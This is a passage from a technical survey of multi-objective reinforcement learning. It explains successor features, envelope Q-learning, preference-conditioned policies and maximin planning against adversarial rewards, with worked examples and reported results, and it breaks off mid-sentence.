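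Alegre, Barreto and colleagues prove that the keyboard cannot solve every task whose weights vary by state, even when the stored policies form a convex coverage set. In an example like theirs, a robot makes a single choice between outcomes with features (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the user wants only the last. Since (1, 1) is the average of the other three, no weights, positive or negative, can make it score higher than all of them.

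The keyboard also makes a library less distinct from a single network. Its meta-policy is a network that takes the customer's weights as input and has to learn by interacting with the environment. In these experiments the base policies also shared one network, which took a policy's weights as input and returned its successor features.

### Features and rewards the designer did not foresee

All these methods need features that can express the rewards of later tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that the rewards of some training tasks can serve as the features. If those rewards are weighted sums of hidden features, and the tasks are varied enough to recover the hidden features from the rewards, then any weighted sum of the hidden features is also a weighted sum of the training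 rewards. Each successor feature is then an ordinary action value for one training task, which deep networks can learn more stably. In a first-person three-dimensional environment, agents built this way had very good policies for new tasks almost immediately.

This leaves the designer with a different difficulty, which is choosing training tasks that span the future ones. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a single reward always has a suitable feature, the reward itself. It is harder to find a few features that serve many rewards. Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent must act well on a new reward without further training, has concentrated on this problem. According to *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), several zero-shot methods use the same successor-feature framework and differ in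 their choice of features.

If the true reward $r$ is not a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens but does not disappear. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\lVert r - r_i \rVert_\infty + \min_j \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_\infty + \epsilon\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the weighted sum that the agent uses in place of $r$, and $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the rewards for which it has stored policies. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a misfit of 0.1 per step can cost up to 2, in a problem where rewards of 1 per step add up to 10. The first term measures the worst misfit over all states and actions. One rare event that the features leave out, such as breaking a vase, therefore counts in full, even if the features describe everything else perfectly.

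### When the environment changes

Stored successor features become inaccurate if the transition probabilities change, for instance because a street closes, and a new weight vector cannot correct them. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) warns that even a slight change in the environment can harm performance on a new task, and proposes a method for learning new successor features for the changed environment. Continual change is harder to handle because, as *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) points out, both the features and the successor features then have to adapt, which can make learning unstable.

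In September 2026 Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, in *Robust Successor Features*, extended the approach to changes in the transition probabilities. They assume that every possible environment is a weighted mixture of known components, as different wind conditions might be for a drone. Each action then has a table of numbers $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ in place of a vector, and its estimated value is

$$\mathbf{p}^{\top} \boldsymbol{\tau}(s,a)\, \mathbf{w},$$

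where $\mathbf{p}$ describes the new environment and $\mathbf{w}$ the new reward. The estimate uses the new environment for the first step only and the old one afterwards. Their version of the loss bound therefore has extra terms for the mismatch, which vanish when the environments are the same.

On grid tasks with unseen combinations of reward and environment, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for a standard network of successor features. The same architecture reached 86.8 percent when only the rewards varied in training and 91.3 percent when only the environments did, so most of the improvement came from experience with different environments. The approach could help the rescue team only if its possible disaster areas were mixtures of known components and the team could determine the proportions from its assessment on site.

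### Errors in the stored values

The theorem that the combination never does worse than the best stored policy also assumes exact action values. If each estimate may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues guarantee only that the combination does at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse. This bound is $20\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.9 and $200\epsilon$ for 0.99.

Taking a maximum makes overestimates especially harmful. Suppose that, in the original street-and-bridge example, the agent estimates the value of driving carefully on the street and then following Fast as 4.5, when the true value is 2. That one error makes the robot drive carefully on the street. It then drives carefully on the bridge and finishes with 3 instead of 4. Fast never drives carefully, so the agent may have little experience to help it correct the estimate. Each additional policy adds estimates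 that could contain such an error, so a larger library is not always safer.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues dealt with this by continuing to update whichever stored successor features determined the current action. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues trained ten networks and used the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each update. They also argue that a keyboard can tolerate errors in the successor features, because the meta-policy only needs to find some weights that lead to the right action. Performance then depends more on how well the meta-policy is trained.

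The set-max policy is much less sensitive to such errors. It needs only one value per stored policy, which engineers can measure by running the policy many times. If each measurement is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the policy with the highest measurement is within $2\epsilon$ of the best stored policy, whatever the discount factor. Set-max also runs only policies that people have already seen from start to finish. A combined policy may be one that nobody has seen run, so a hospital that validates each treatment protocol, or a rescue team that trains for each plan, would have to approve the combination before using it.

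## Training one network that takes the preference as input

A stored set of policies grows with the number of trade-offs that matter. The earlier example with ten steps and 20 objectives needed 1,024 policies, but they all follow one short rule, which is to collect whichever of the two objectives has the larger weight at each step. A neural network that takes the weights as input along with the state could learn that rule directly. The user enters a weight vector, and the network acts on it without searching a stored set or training further. Advocates of this approach, called a preference-conditioned policy, regard it as a substitute for the whole set.

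By 2012 Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli had given the preference weights to a value estimator as an extra input, and in 2019 Abels and colleagues trained a single deep network for all weights. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, the method that later work most often builds on or competes with. One of the paper's examples is a virtual assistant whose users sometimes want a thorough conversation and sometimes a short one.

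### How envelope Q-learning works

The network takes a state $s$ and a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. For each action $a$, it outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, which contains the expected total for each objective if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally for $\mathbf{w}$. With four actions and two objectives, the network outputs eight numbers. To choose an action, the agent computes the weighted sum of each action's vector using the weights in $\mathbf{w}$ and takes the action with the largest sum.

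During training, the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, receives the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$, and adjusts $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ towards the target

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\, \mathbf{w}'} \ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}').$$

Abels and colleagues maximised over actions only. The envelope update also maximises over other weight vectors $\mathbf{w}'$, using $\mathbf{w}$ to score the network's predictions for each. Suppose the delivery robot's network, given a weight of 0.4 on speed, still predicts policy D's totals of (1, 10) from the next state, which are worth 6.4. From training at a weight of 0.6, it has already learned to predict policy B's totals of (8, 7). These are worth 7.4 at a weight of 0.4, so the envelope update uses them immediately, whereas the simpler update would have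 to discover B again.

Envelope Q-learning uses the same maximisation as generalized policy improvement, but over the network's policies for other weights instead of a library of policies. It does this only to compute training targets. When the agent acts, it uses only the predictions for its current weights.

A stored transition contains the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state, and stays valid whatever weights the agent was following at the time. Yang and colleagues therefore reuse old experience under new weights, a form of hindsight experience replay. Each update draws a batch of stored transitions and a separate batch of weight vectors, and trains on every pairing. With 32 transitions and 8 weight vectors, that gives 256 targets. The sampled weight vectors are also the candidates for $\mathbf{w}'$, since searching all possible weights is infeasible.

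The training loss has two parts. The first is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target vector. It keeps predictions close to totals the agent can obtain, but it is hard to minimise because the best vector jumps as the weights change. The second compares only the weighted sums of the two vectors, so at equal weights it is the same for a prediction of (10, 0) as for (0, 10). Training starts on the first part and gradually shifts to the second.

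### What the convergence result covers

Yang and colleagues prove convergence for the exact update, which applies to every state, action and weight vector at once. Repeating this update leads to the best achievable value for every $\mathbf{w}$, although where two policies tie, the table may hold either one's vector. The proof relies on the update being a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most $\gamma$. They measure this distance by comparing the two tables' entries for each $\mathbf{w}$ after weighting both by $\mathbf{w}$.

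That step is too strong as stated. Two tables can agree everywhere except in the entry for equal weights, where one has (0, 0) and the other (10, −10). Both entries are worth 0 at equal weights, so the distance between the tables is zero. But (10, −10) is worth 10 under a preference for the first objective alone, and the envelope update carries that difference into the target for that preference, so the distance is no longer zero after one update. The conclusion still holds, because the highest value of any entry under $\mathbf{w}$ changes as in ordinary value iteration for $\mathbf{w}$, and from the first update onwards the entry for $\mathbf{w}$ attains that value.

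The simpler update converges to the same values, since for each fixed $\mathbf{w}$ it is ordinary Q-learning. Any advantage of the envelope update is therefore in learning speed, which has to be shown by experiment. In one experiment, the agent moves through a fruit tree, turning left or right at each fork until it reaches a leaf holding amounts of six nutrients. Every leaf is best for some weighting. With 64 leaves, envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 out of 1 for recovering the optimal outcomes, compared with 0.914 for the simpler update. Both were nearly perfect with 32 leaves and worse with 128. On Deep Sea Treasure the two hardly differed. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the envelope agent's average utility was about twice as high (321 against 163), but the standard deviations across five runs were also large (147 and 78).

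The proof does not apply to any of these networks. If every round of training came within $\epsilon$ of the exact update, the final error would be at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but nothing guarantees that a network stays that close. Searching more weight vectors also makes the maximum more likely to be an overestimate, as a larger library does in generalized policy improvement.

### Recovering a hidden preference

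Sometimes nobody can state the weights, but the agent receives a single score that reflects them. In that case, Yang and colleagues leave the network unchanged and search for the weights to give it as input. They draw weight vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, run the agent with each one, and shift the centre of the distribution towards those that earned higher scores.

On the fruit tree, where each test rewarded only one nutrient, the search put a weight of 0.96 on protein after 15 episodes when only protein counted. It did less well on Super Mario, where after 100 episodes it gave the largest weight to the right objective in three of five games. When only time counted, it gave the most weight to staying alive, and when only defeating enemies counted, it gave the most weight to coins. Because the search looks only for weights that produce a high score, it cannot determine which of two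 weight vectors the user holds if both lead to the same behavior, however many episodes it runs.

### Keeping a population of separate policies

Other work in robot control used a separate network for each policy. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) proposed PGMORL, which maintains a population of policies and uses a model to predict how much further training would improve each one on each objective. It continues training the most promising policies, then interpolates between the policies it has found to obtain a continuous set.

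*C-MORL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) replaced the forecasts with constraints. It first trains a few policies for evenly spaced weights. It then picks the policies with the widest gaps around them on the front and extends each in several directions, maximising one objective while keeping the others above a limit. In the version that worked best, the limit was 90 percent of the score from the previous step. Starting from policy B at (8, 7), for instance, the robot would gain as much speed as it could while keeping energy saving at 6.3 or more. Because the limit is recalculated at each step, energy saving could fall to 4.1 after five steps. When a user arrives, C-MORL uses the set-max policy.

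Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches with equal amounts of training. On a lunar lander task with four objectives, C-MORL achieved an average utility of 23.5, while envelope Q-learning achieved −28.4. The gap was small on the fruit tree task, where C-MORL scored 6.53 and envelope Q-learning 6.15. C-MORL's running time grows in proportion to the number of objectives, while the running time of PGMORL's selection step grows exponentially. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, PGMORL exceeded the 100-hour limit.

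Separate policies have to share the training budget. With 1.5 million steps in total, six initial policies did slightly better than three, but eleven did worse than either because each had too little training. Liu and colleagues prove that strict enough limits lead to a Pareto-optimal policy, but in practice they use looser limits because the strict ones rule out useful policies and require constant re-evaluation.

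### Asking for a return instead of a weighting

In 2022 Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé introduced Pareto conditioned networks, which take a target return vector as input instead of weights. As *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes, this turns the problem into classification. The network learns to predict the action the agent took in a recorded episode, given the state and the return the episode went on to achieve.

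A user of such a network can ask for (3, 8) and get the delivery robot's policy C, which no weighted sum would select. But the user has to know which returns are achievable. No policy achieves (14, 10). In a random environment, the user can also get a different return from the one requested. For example, the earlier gamble returns (4, 0) on heads and (0, 4) on tails. Every recorded episode that returned (4, 0) took the gamble, so a network asked for (4, 0) will take it too, and the user will get (0, 4) half the time.

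### Describing the reward to the network

Four designs from 2026 each changed a different part of the recipe. In April, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint* changed the input. It builds on a method that learns to act well for any reward at all, using two networks. The forward network $\mathbf{F}$ and the backward network $\mathbf{B}$ are trained so that $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{B}(s',a')$ estimates how often an agent that starts with action $a$ in state $s$ will later take action $a'$ in state $s'$, relative to how common that pair is in the data. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ tells the networks which policy the agent follows. Multiplying the visits by the reward $R$ and adding them up gives

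$$Q(s,a,\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{B}(s',a')\, R(s',a')\right].$$

The backward network thus provides the features that the designer would otherwise have to choose. For a given preference, the agent computes the weighted reward of each stored transition and averages to get $\mathbf{z}$.

With two objectives, these exact averages cover only a plane in a space of many dimensions, so an agent trained on them alone would see little variety. The method instead computes $\mathbf{z}$ from small random batches. The resulting vectors scatter around the exact ones and give the agent additional tasks to practice. When the original method drew $\mathbf{z}$ purely at random, it trained on rewards unlike any that users would have, and performed poorly.

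The evidence for this design is experimental. In the most relevant test, the agents trained only on weight vectors that put everything on one objective, plus the vector of equal weights, so a problem with three objectives had four training preferences. Under this restriction, two leading preference-conditioned networks became clearly worse over the full range of weights, while the new method lost very little. After learning to control a hopping robot with two objectives, the new method also performed well when the test reward included a third objective, jump height, that was missing during training. It can do this because it can compute a new $\mathbf{z}$ for any reward that it can evaluate on stored transitions. The method's main weakness is exploration, particularly where rewards are rare.

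### A target that moves smoothly with the preference

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, changed the objective in May. Weighted sums give a network an awkward function to learn, because the best return can jump, as the delivery robot's does when the weight on speed passes 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of policies A and B is equally good. Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version of Chebyshev scoring instead:

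$$u(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(I_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is a "utopia point" at least as good as anything achievable on each objective, and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. When $\tau$ is small, maximising $u$ approximately minimises the largest weighted shortfall from $\mathbf{I}$.

If the robot's utopia point is (14, 10), randomisation is allowed and $\tau$ is close to zero, the best return is about (9.41, 5.59) at a weight of 0.49 and about (9.59, 5.41) at 0.51. Kubo and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, each preference with only positive weights has exactly one best return vector, which is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal vector is best for some preference. They also prove that, as long as no weight falls below a fixed minimum, a small change in the weights changes the return by at most a constant multiple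 of that amount. A user who sweeps through the weights can therefore expect to pass close to every point on the front.

The algorithm turns the nonlinear problem into a series of ordinary ones. In each round it calculates how much a small gain on each objective would currently add to $u$, uses those numbers as temporary weights, and solves for a better policy, with a penalty for moving far from the previous one. After $k$ rounds the shortfall in $u$ is at most a constant divided by $k$. The policy produced by each round also varies continuously with the weights.

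Here, however, the weights penalise shortfalls rather than act as exchange rates between objectives. A customer who values speed and energy saving at 0.9 and 0.1 would receive returns of about (13.1, 1.9), worth 11.98, when policy A is worth 12.7. The theory also judges policies by their expected returns and applies only to the tabular version. Kubo and colleagues tested the neural version on eight tasks with discrete actions, where it had the best average rank for hypervolume among six methods, 1.75 compared with 4.12 for C-MORL. Its lead in average utility was within the margin of error. For continuous control they tested a reduced version, because the full update is hard to keep stable there.

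### A few policies and a router

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, October 2026) presents a method that trains a handful of basis policies, a middle ground between one network and a large set of policies. For each recorded run, the method estimates which basis policy would earn the most under the current preference weights, and trains only that policy on the run. For a new user, it uses the set-max policy, as C-MORL does.

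Zhang and colleagues also ask when experience gathered for one preference helps with another. They assume $K$ basis policies and define a conflict coefficient $\Gamma$, which measures how far the states and actions that each policy visits differ from the average over all $K$. It is 0 when every policy visits the same ones equally often, and reaches its maximum of $K-1$ when no two policies overlap. Over $T$ episodes, the total shortfall compared with the best policy for each preference grows at most in proportion to

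$$H\sqrt{C\,(1+\Gamma)\,T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $C$ measures how hard the environment is to explore. No algorithm can improve on the dependence on $\Gamma$ and $T$ by more than logarithmic factors.

A large number of policies does not always mean much conflict. In the ten-step example, half of the 1,024 policies choose each objective at any given step, so $\Gamma$ is only 1. But the theorem assumes that every optimal policy's behavior is a mixture of the basis policies' behavior. Since a mixture cannot do better than its best member, the basis policies must then already form a convex coverage set. The small ensembles in the experiments were far from meeting this assumption. On a simulated hopping robot, the average misfit was 0.443 with three basis policies and 0.231 with 15. A relaxed version of the theorem allows for some misfit,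 but both versions apply to a more idealized algorithm than the one tested.

The experiments support the link between conflict and routing. As the distance between two goals grew, $\Gamma$ rose from 0 to 1, and the amount by which routing reduced regret rose from 0 to 36. On a simulated running robot, assigning runs to policies at random reached a hypervolume of only 3.17 million, against 5.17 million with routing, so the benefit did not come merely from having more networks. Three to five basis policies worked best on the robot tasks.

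### Learning trade-offs from recordings

The last of the four, in November, used a different source of training data. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that developed envelope Q-learning) trained their model, FP2, entirely on 1.8 million recorded demonstrations from six simulated robot-control tasks. FP2 starts with random noise and transforms it step by step into a short sequence of states and actions, guided by the weights, a phrase such as "run economically" and a target return. During use, the target return is always set to the maximum, so users express their preference through the weights and the phrase.

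The model trains in three stages, first on a broad mix of good and bad runs, then on the runs that few or no others in the collection dominate, and finally on a small number of runs for a new preference or task. In tests where the recordings left out 30 percent of the data, FP2 had a higher hypervolume than the previous best method on 11 of 12 tasks. The median improvement was only about 1 percent over a wider set of 36 comparisons, but FP2's solutions were spread more evenly along the front. Removing the phrases had little effect on most tasks, while removing the numerical weights clearly reduced performance.

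After 1,000 further training steps, FP2 also adapted to a new task and did better than a model trained from scratch. The gain could come from general training in robot control rather than from trade-offs that transfer between tasks, and the experiments did not separate these explanations.

### What a stored set still offers

Replacing three delivery policies with a single network saves a trivial amount of storage. A single network becomes valuable when there are too many trade-offs to list, or when training at some weights improves its behavior at others. But all preferences share the same parameters, and Liu and colleagues warn that updates for different preferences can then conflict, making learning unstable and leaving some preferences poorly served. How serious this is remains unclear, since C-MORL's separate policies outperformed envelope Q-learning and a single network later outperformed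 C-MORL.

Sharing one network also complicates maintenance. Adding a policy to a stored set leaves the others unchanged, but retraining a shared network for one customer may alter the policy that every other customer gets. FP2's final stage penalizes moving far from the earlier parameters. Without the penalty, further training on one hopping task lowered the hypervolume from 3.63 to 2.11, which was worse than no further training.

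A stored policy can be certified on its own, because measuring its return vector once is enough to calculate its weighted return for any weighting. A preference-conditioned network can produce a different policy for each of infinitely many inputs, and good results at weights of 0.4 and 0.5 do not guarantee a good result at 0.45. Engineers can instead choose a finite list of inputs, measure the network's returns on each, and allow no others. For a customer with a weight of 0.45, the system then uses the tested input with the highest return under that weight, even if the input itself represents a different weight.

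## Preparing for the worst reward

The methods described so far try to serve every weighting well. A more cautious designer may only want to be sure that the agent never does very badly, whichever reward turns out to be true. The usual approach is to imagine an adversary who looks at what the agent has prepared and then picks the least favourable reward in the set considered possible. The designer judges each policy by its value under that reward, and looks for the policy that does best:

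$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W}}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}.$$

The maximin value is the highest return an agent can guarantee, whichever candidate reward is true. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an agent that can take one of two routes. The top route earns 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. The maximin choice is the bottom route, which guarantees 90. Compared with the top route, it earns 10 less if the first reward is true and 20 more if the second is.

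In this example, the candidate rewards come from watching an expert, who took the top route. The designers assume only that the expert scored within 25 points of the best possible score. The expert lost 20 points under the second reward, so the designers can't rule that reward out. Apprenticeship learning, an older approach that requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward, would choose the top route.

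The maximin answer depends on how much the designers trust the expert. If they were certain the expert had acted optimally, the only rewards left would be mixtures with at least two thirds of the weight on the first reward. The top route earns at least 90 under all of those mixtures, so the bottom route would lose its advantage.

Huang and colleagues also consider moving the agent to an environment with features that the expert never encountered. The weight of such a feature can't be inferred from the expert's behavior, so in the worst case the feature is harmful. In their experiments, the agent avoided states that might have bad effects and imitated the expert elsewhere. By the same reasoning, it would avoid an unfamiliar feature that was actually valuable.

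### Why the best single policy may randomise

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example in which the cautious policy has to randomise. An agent chooses between the same two actions at every step. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and can't observe its reward. If it always takes the same action, it may get nothing. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step, it gets 0.5 per step on average whichever action has the reward, for a discounted total of 5 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

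In the earlier delivery example, policy B alone guaranteed 7. Randomising so that D runs on 10 percent of shifts likewise raised the guarantee to 7.3.

If there is a finite list of candidate rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_K$, a linear program finds the best policy. It uses the table $x(s,a)$ of discounted visits, which has to satisfy the balance equations given earlier:

$$\max\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \leq \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ \text{ for every } i.$$

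A linear program also works when the candidates fill a polytope that the designer can describe with a manageable number of inequalities. Huang and colleagues address a harder case, in which an expert's behavior implies a separate inequality for every policy the expert could have followed instead. They prove that an efficient solver for ordinary decision problems is enough to solve the maximin problem in polynomial time. The resulting policy is a random mixture of policies that the solver returned. This exact method can be slow in practice, so they also give an approximate one whose error after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

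### Adding policies against an adversarial reward

Zahavy and colleagues apply the same caution to a set of policies. Their agent learns the reward before it acts and then uses the set-max policy, so the problem has three layers:

$$\max_{\{\pi^1, \ldots, \pi^n\}}\ \min_{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert \leq 1}\ \max_{i}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\psi}^{i}.$$

The designer chooses $n$ policies, the adversary sees them and chooses a reward, and the agent then picks the best of the policies for that reward. The adversary can use any weight vector of length at most 1, including those with negative entries. The successor features $\boldsymbol{\psi}^i$ are rescaled so that each entry lies between 0 and 1.

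Searching through all possible sets would be too difficult, so Zahavy and colleagues build the set one policy at a time:

1. Train a policy for a random reward.
2. Find the reward under which the best stored policy is worth the least.
3. Train a new policy for that reward.
4. If the new policy is worth more under that reward than every stored one, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 minimizes the maximum of several linear functions over the ball of allowed weights. This maximum is convex, so standard software can solve the problem quickly. Step 3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and takes most of the computing time.

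Suppose an agent is always in one of two zones, and each zone has its own feature. The first policy stays in zone 1, so its successor features are (1, 0). Its worst reward is (−1, 0), which gives it a value of −1. A policy trained for that reward stays in zone 2 and gets a value of 0, so the algorithm adds it. The worst reward for the pair is about (−0.71, −0.71), which penalises both zones equally. Every policy has a value of about −0.71 under that reward, so the algorithm stops.

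Zahavy and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm adds strictly raises the worst-case value. Because the ball is round, only one reward attains the minimum. The new policy improves on that minimum under this reward, and the stored set already exceeded it under all the others. If each weight could instead range separately from −1 to 1, the worst reward would be −1 on every feature whatever the agent had stored, so the algorithm would train one policy for that reward and then stop.

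They also prove that when the algorithm stops, adding any single policy would not help. No other set of policies could do better either, because no policy is worth more under the last adversarial reward than the best one already stored, and any other set would also be evaluated under that reward. These results assume that step 3 always finds an optimal policy.

The worst-case value has a simple upper bound when exactly one feature is active at each step. The successor features are then the shares of time each feature is active, so they sum to 1. A reward of $-1/\sqrt{d}$ on each of the $d$ features has length 1 and gives every policy a value of exactly $-1/\sqrt{d}$. No set of policies can therefore guarantee more than $-1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about −0.71 with two features and −0.45 with five.

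A stored policy is "active" if it ties for best under the current adversarial reward. Zahavy and colleagues prove that deleting all the inactive policies does not lower the worst-case value or stop the algorithm from improving at its next step. They recommend doing this when memory is limited.

### Results on grids and simulated bodies

The first tests used a ten-by-ten grid with four classes of item, whose weights determined whether the agent should collect or avoid them. A fifth feature marked empty squares. The worst-case value rose with each added policy and reached its maximum after three iterations. Generalized policy improvement over the same policies did better than the set-max policy under the rewards that were worst for set-max. There is no known way to compute the worst reward for generalized policy improvement itself.

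Zahavy and colleagues compared their adversarial algorithm with two simpler ways of choosing what to train. One trained a policy for each feature in turn, and the other used random rewards. With ten features, their algorithm had a clearly better worst-case value than either. They then measured the set-max policy's average value over 500 random test rewards.

| Average value over random rewards | Policies needed, adversarial rewards | Policies needed, simpler methods |
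|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 7 and 9 |

These figures are averages rather than guarantees, and they somewhat surprised Zahavy and colleagues, whose algorithm doesn't aim for a good average. They acknowledge that the advantage looks small when the methods have the same number of policies, but calculating the adversarial reward adds little to the computation needed to train a policy.

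They also tried requiring the weights to average zero, which excludes rewards that penalise everything equally. More of the policies then mattered for the worst case, and each one concentrated more on particular items.

The second set of tests used six simulated bodies, from a pendulum with three observed quantities to a two-legged walker with 24. Rewards were weighted sums of these quantities, mostly positions and velocities, and each policy trained for two million steps. The worst-case value again rose with each iteration. Although nobody rewarded the bodies for walking or running, they learned several ways of moving and some postures that the researchers labelled yoga poses.

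### Why no set beats one randomised policy

Only a few of the policies in these sets were active. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, offer a likely explanation. For any convex set of rewards $\mathcal{W}$ (closed and bounded, as in all the examples here),

$$\max_{\{\pi^1, \ldots, \pi^n\}} \min_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W}} \max_{i}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\psi}^{i} \ \leq\ \min_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W}} \max_{\pi}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi} \ =\ \max_{\pi} \min_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W}}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}.$$

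The inequality holds because an agent choosing among all policies does at least as well as one choosing among $n$ of them. The equality is John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because the value is linear in the weights and in the successor features, and both range over convex sets as long as policies may randomise. The expression on the right is the maximin value of a single policy. So no set of policies can guarantee more than the best single randomised policy, even though an agent with a set learns the reward before it acts and an agent with a single policy doesn't need to.

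For the delivery robot, both values are 7.3. An agent that stores all five policies does worst when the weight on speed is 0.3. At that weight, policies B and D are both worth 7.3, so knowing the weight doesn't help the agent. In the two-zone example, a single policy that spends half its time in each zone has successor features (0.5, 0.5). Its worst-case value is −0.71, the same as for the pair of policies.

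The search can end with just one policy, which the 2021 follow-up considered a weakness because its goal was varied behavior. When it used adversarial rewards to teach a simulated walker different ways of standing, variety stopped increasing after three iterations. It also linked the algorithm to a standard method for finding the point of a convex set closest to the origin, and used that link to show that the algorithm's error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

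The argument fails if policies must be deterministic. B alone guarantees 7, but storing D as well raises the guarantee to 7.3, which achieves the same as randomizing. With $d$ objectives and non-negative weights that sum to 1, the designer needs at most $d$ deterministic policies to match the best mixture's guarantee, because some maximin mixture contains no more than $d$ and storing those policies separately guarantees at least as much as mixing them.

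It also fails if the set of rewards is not convex. Suppose that every customer cares only about speed or only about energy saving. A and D together guarantee 10, because a customer who cares about speed gets 14 from A and one who cares about energy saving gets 10 from D. The best single randomised policy guarantees only 7.3. The rescue team's set of rewards is not convex either, because the team faces a few possible layouts of the disaster area, and a blend of two layouts is not a possible layout.

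*Robust Markov Decision Processes* makes a related point about the agent with two actions. If that agent could see its reward, it could try one action and then keep to whichever action is rewarded, which would raise its expected total from 5 to 9.5. But if the average of the two rewards is also possible, the adversary can choose it. Both actions then give 0.5 at every step, so the agent learns nothing useful and gets 5. The designer should therefore check whether compromise rewards like this one can really occur before relying on a worst-case figure, because they can remove all the benefit of observing the reward.

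### What the worst case leaves out

The delivery robot example also shows which policies the algorithm can miss. Suppose the engineers allow only non-negative weights that sum to 1, and start with a weight of 0.4 on speed.

| Policies stored | Worst weight on speed | Value there | Best policy for that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 7 | D, worth 10 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 7.3 | B or D, worth 7.3 |

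The algorithm stops with B and D and never finds A. A customer who cares only about speed gets 8 from B, whereas A would have given 14. If the engineers had started at a weight of 1, the algorithm would have found A first, then D, then B. But A is worth only 4.9 at a weight of 0.3, so it is inactive, and the rule for saving memory would delete it.

Alegre and colleagues saw the same thing when they compared this algorithm, which they call worst-case policy iteration, with SFOLS. They measured the average return in Deep Sea Treasure over 64 random weightings, with 30 random seeds. Worst-case policy iteration stopped learning new policies once it had solved the task with the lowest optimal value, while SFOLS and a method that chose weights at random kept improving.

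In this environment, every dive takes time and brings up some treasure, so the worst weighting for any policy is the one that counts only time. Once the agent has stored the quickest dive, no other policy can raise the worst-case value, so the algorithm never searches for the more valuable treasures.

The worst-case method had an early advantage in the other two environments. In Four Room, its set of policies was better for the first five iterations, but it then settled on a suboptimal set. In the robot-arm task with four targets, its policies covered a larger hypervolume for the first six iterations, but its average return over the test weights never reached that of SFOLS. An adversarial reward can therefore be a good choice for someone who can train only a few policies. All these comparisons used averages or coverage, which the worst-case method doesn't try to maximise. They show how far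 it can fall short on those measures even after reaching its own goal, but they don't show that it fails at that goal.

Another difficulty is that the worst-case value depends on where each scale's zero is. Suppose the engineers subtract 10 from every policy's speed score. No customer's ranking of the policies changes, because at any given weight every policy loses the same amount. But speed is now the lower score for most policies, and the best cautious mixture changes from 90 percent B and 10 percent D to 75 percent A and 25 percent B. Regret doesn't have this problem, because it compares each policy with the best one for the same reward.

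The worst-case view is therefore most useful when the zero point of the reward scale is meaningful and the designer has to guarantee a minimum reward. If a contract required the robot to score at least 7 for every customer, policy B alone would be enough. However, a particular customer can't tell from the worst-case value how much better another policy would have been for them.

### Trading the worst case against the best guess

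Engineers often have a best guess at the reward as well as a range of possibilities. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), object that pure worst-case planning gives this guess no special role. It can also produce a policy that is mediocre under every reward, and the answer depends heavily on the boundaries of the reward set, which are often somewhat arbitrary. They propose to maximise a weighted sum,

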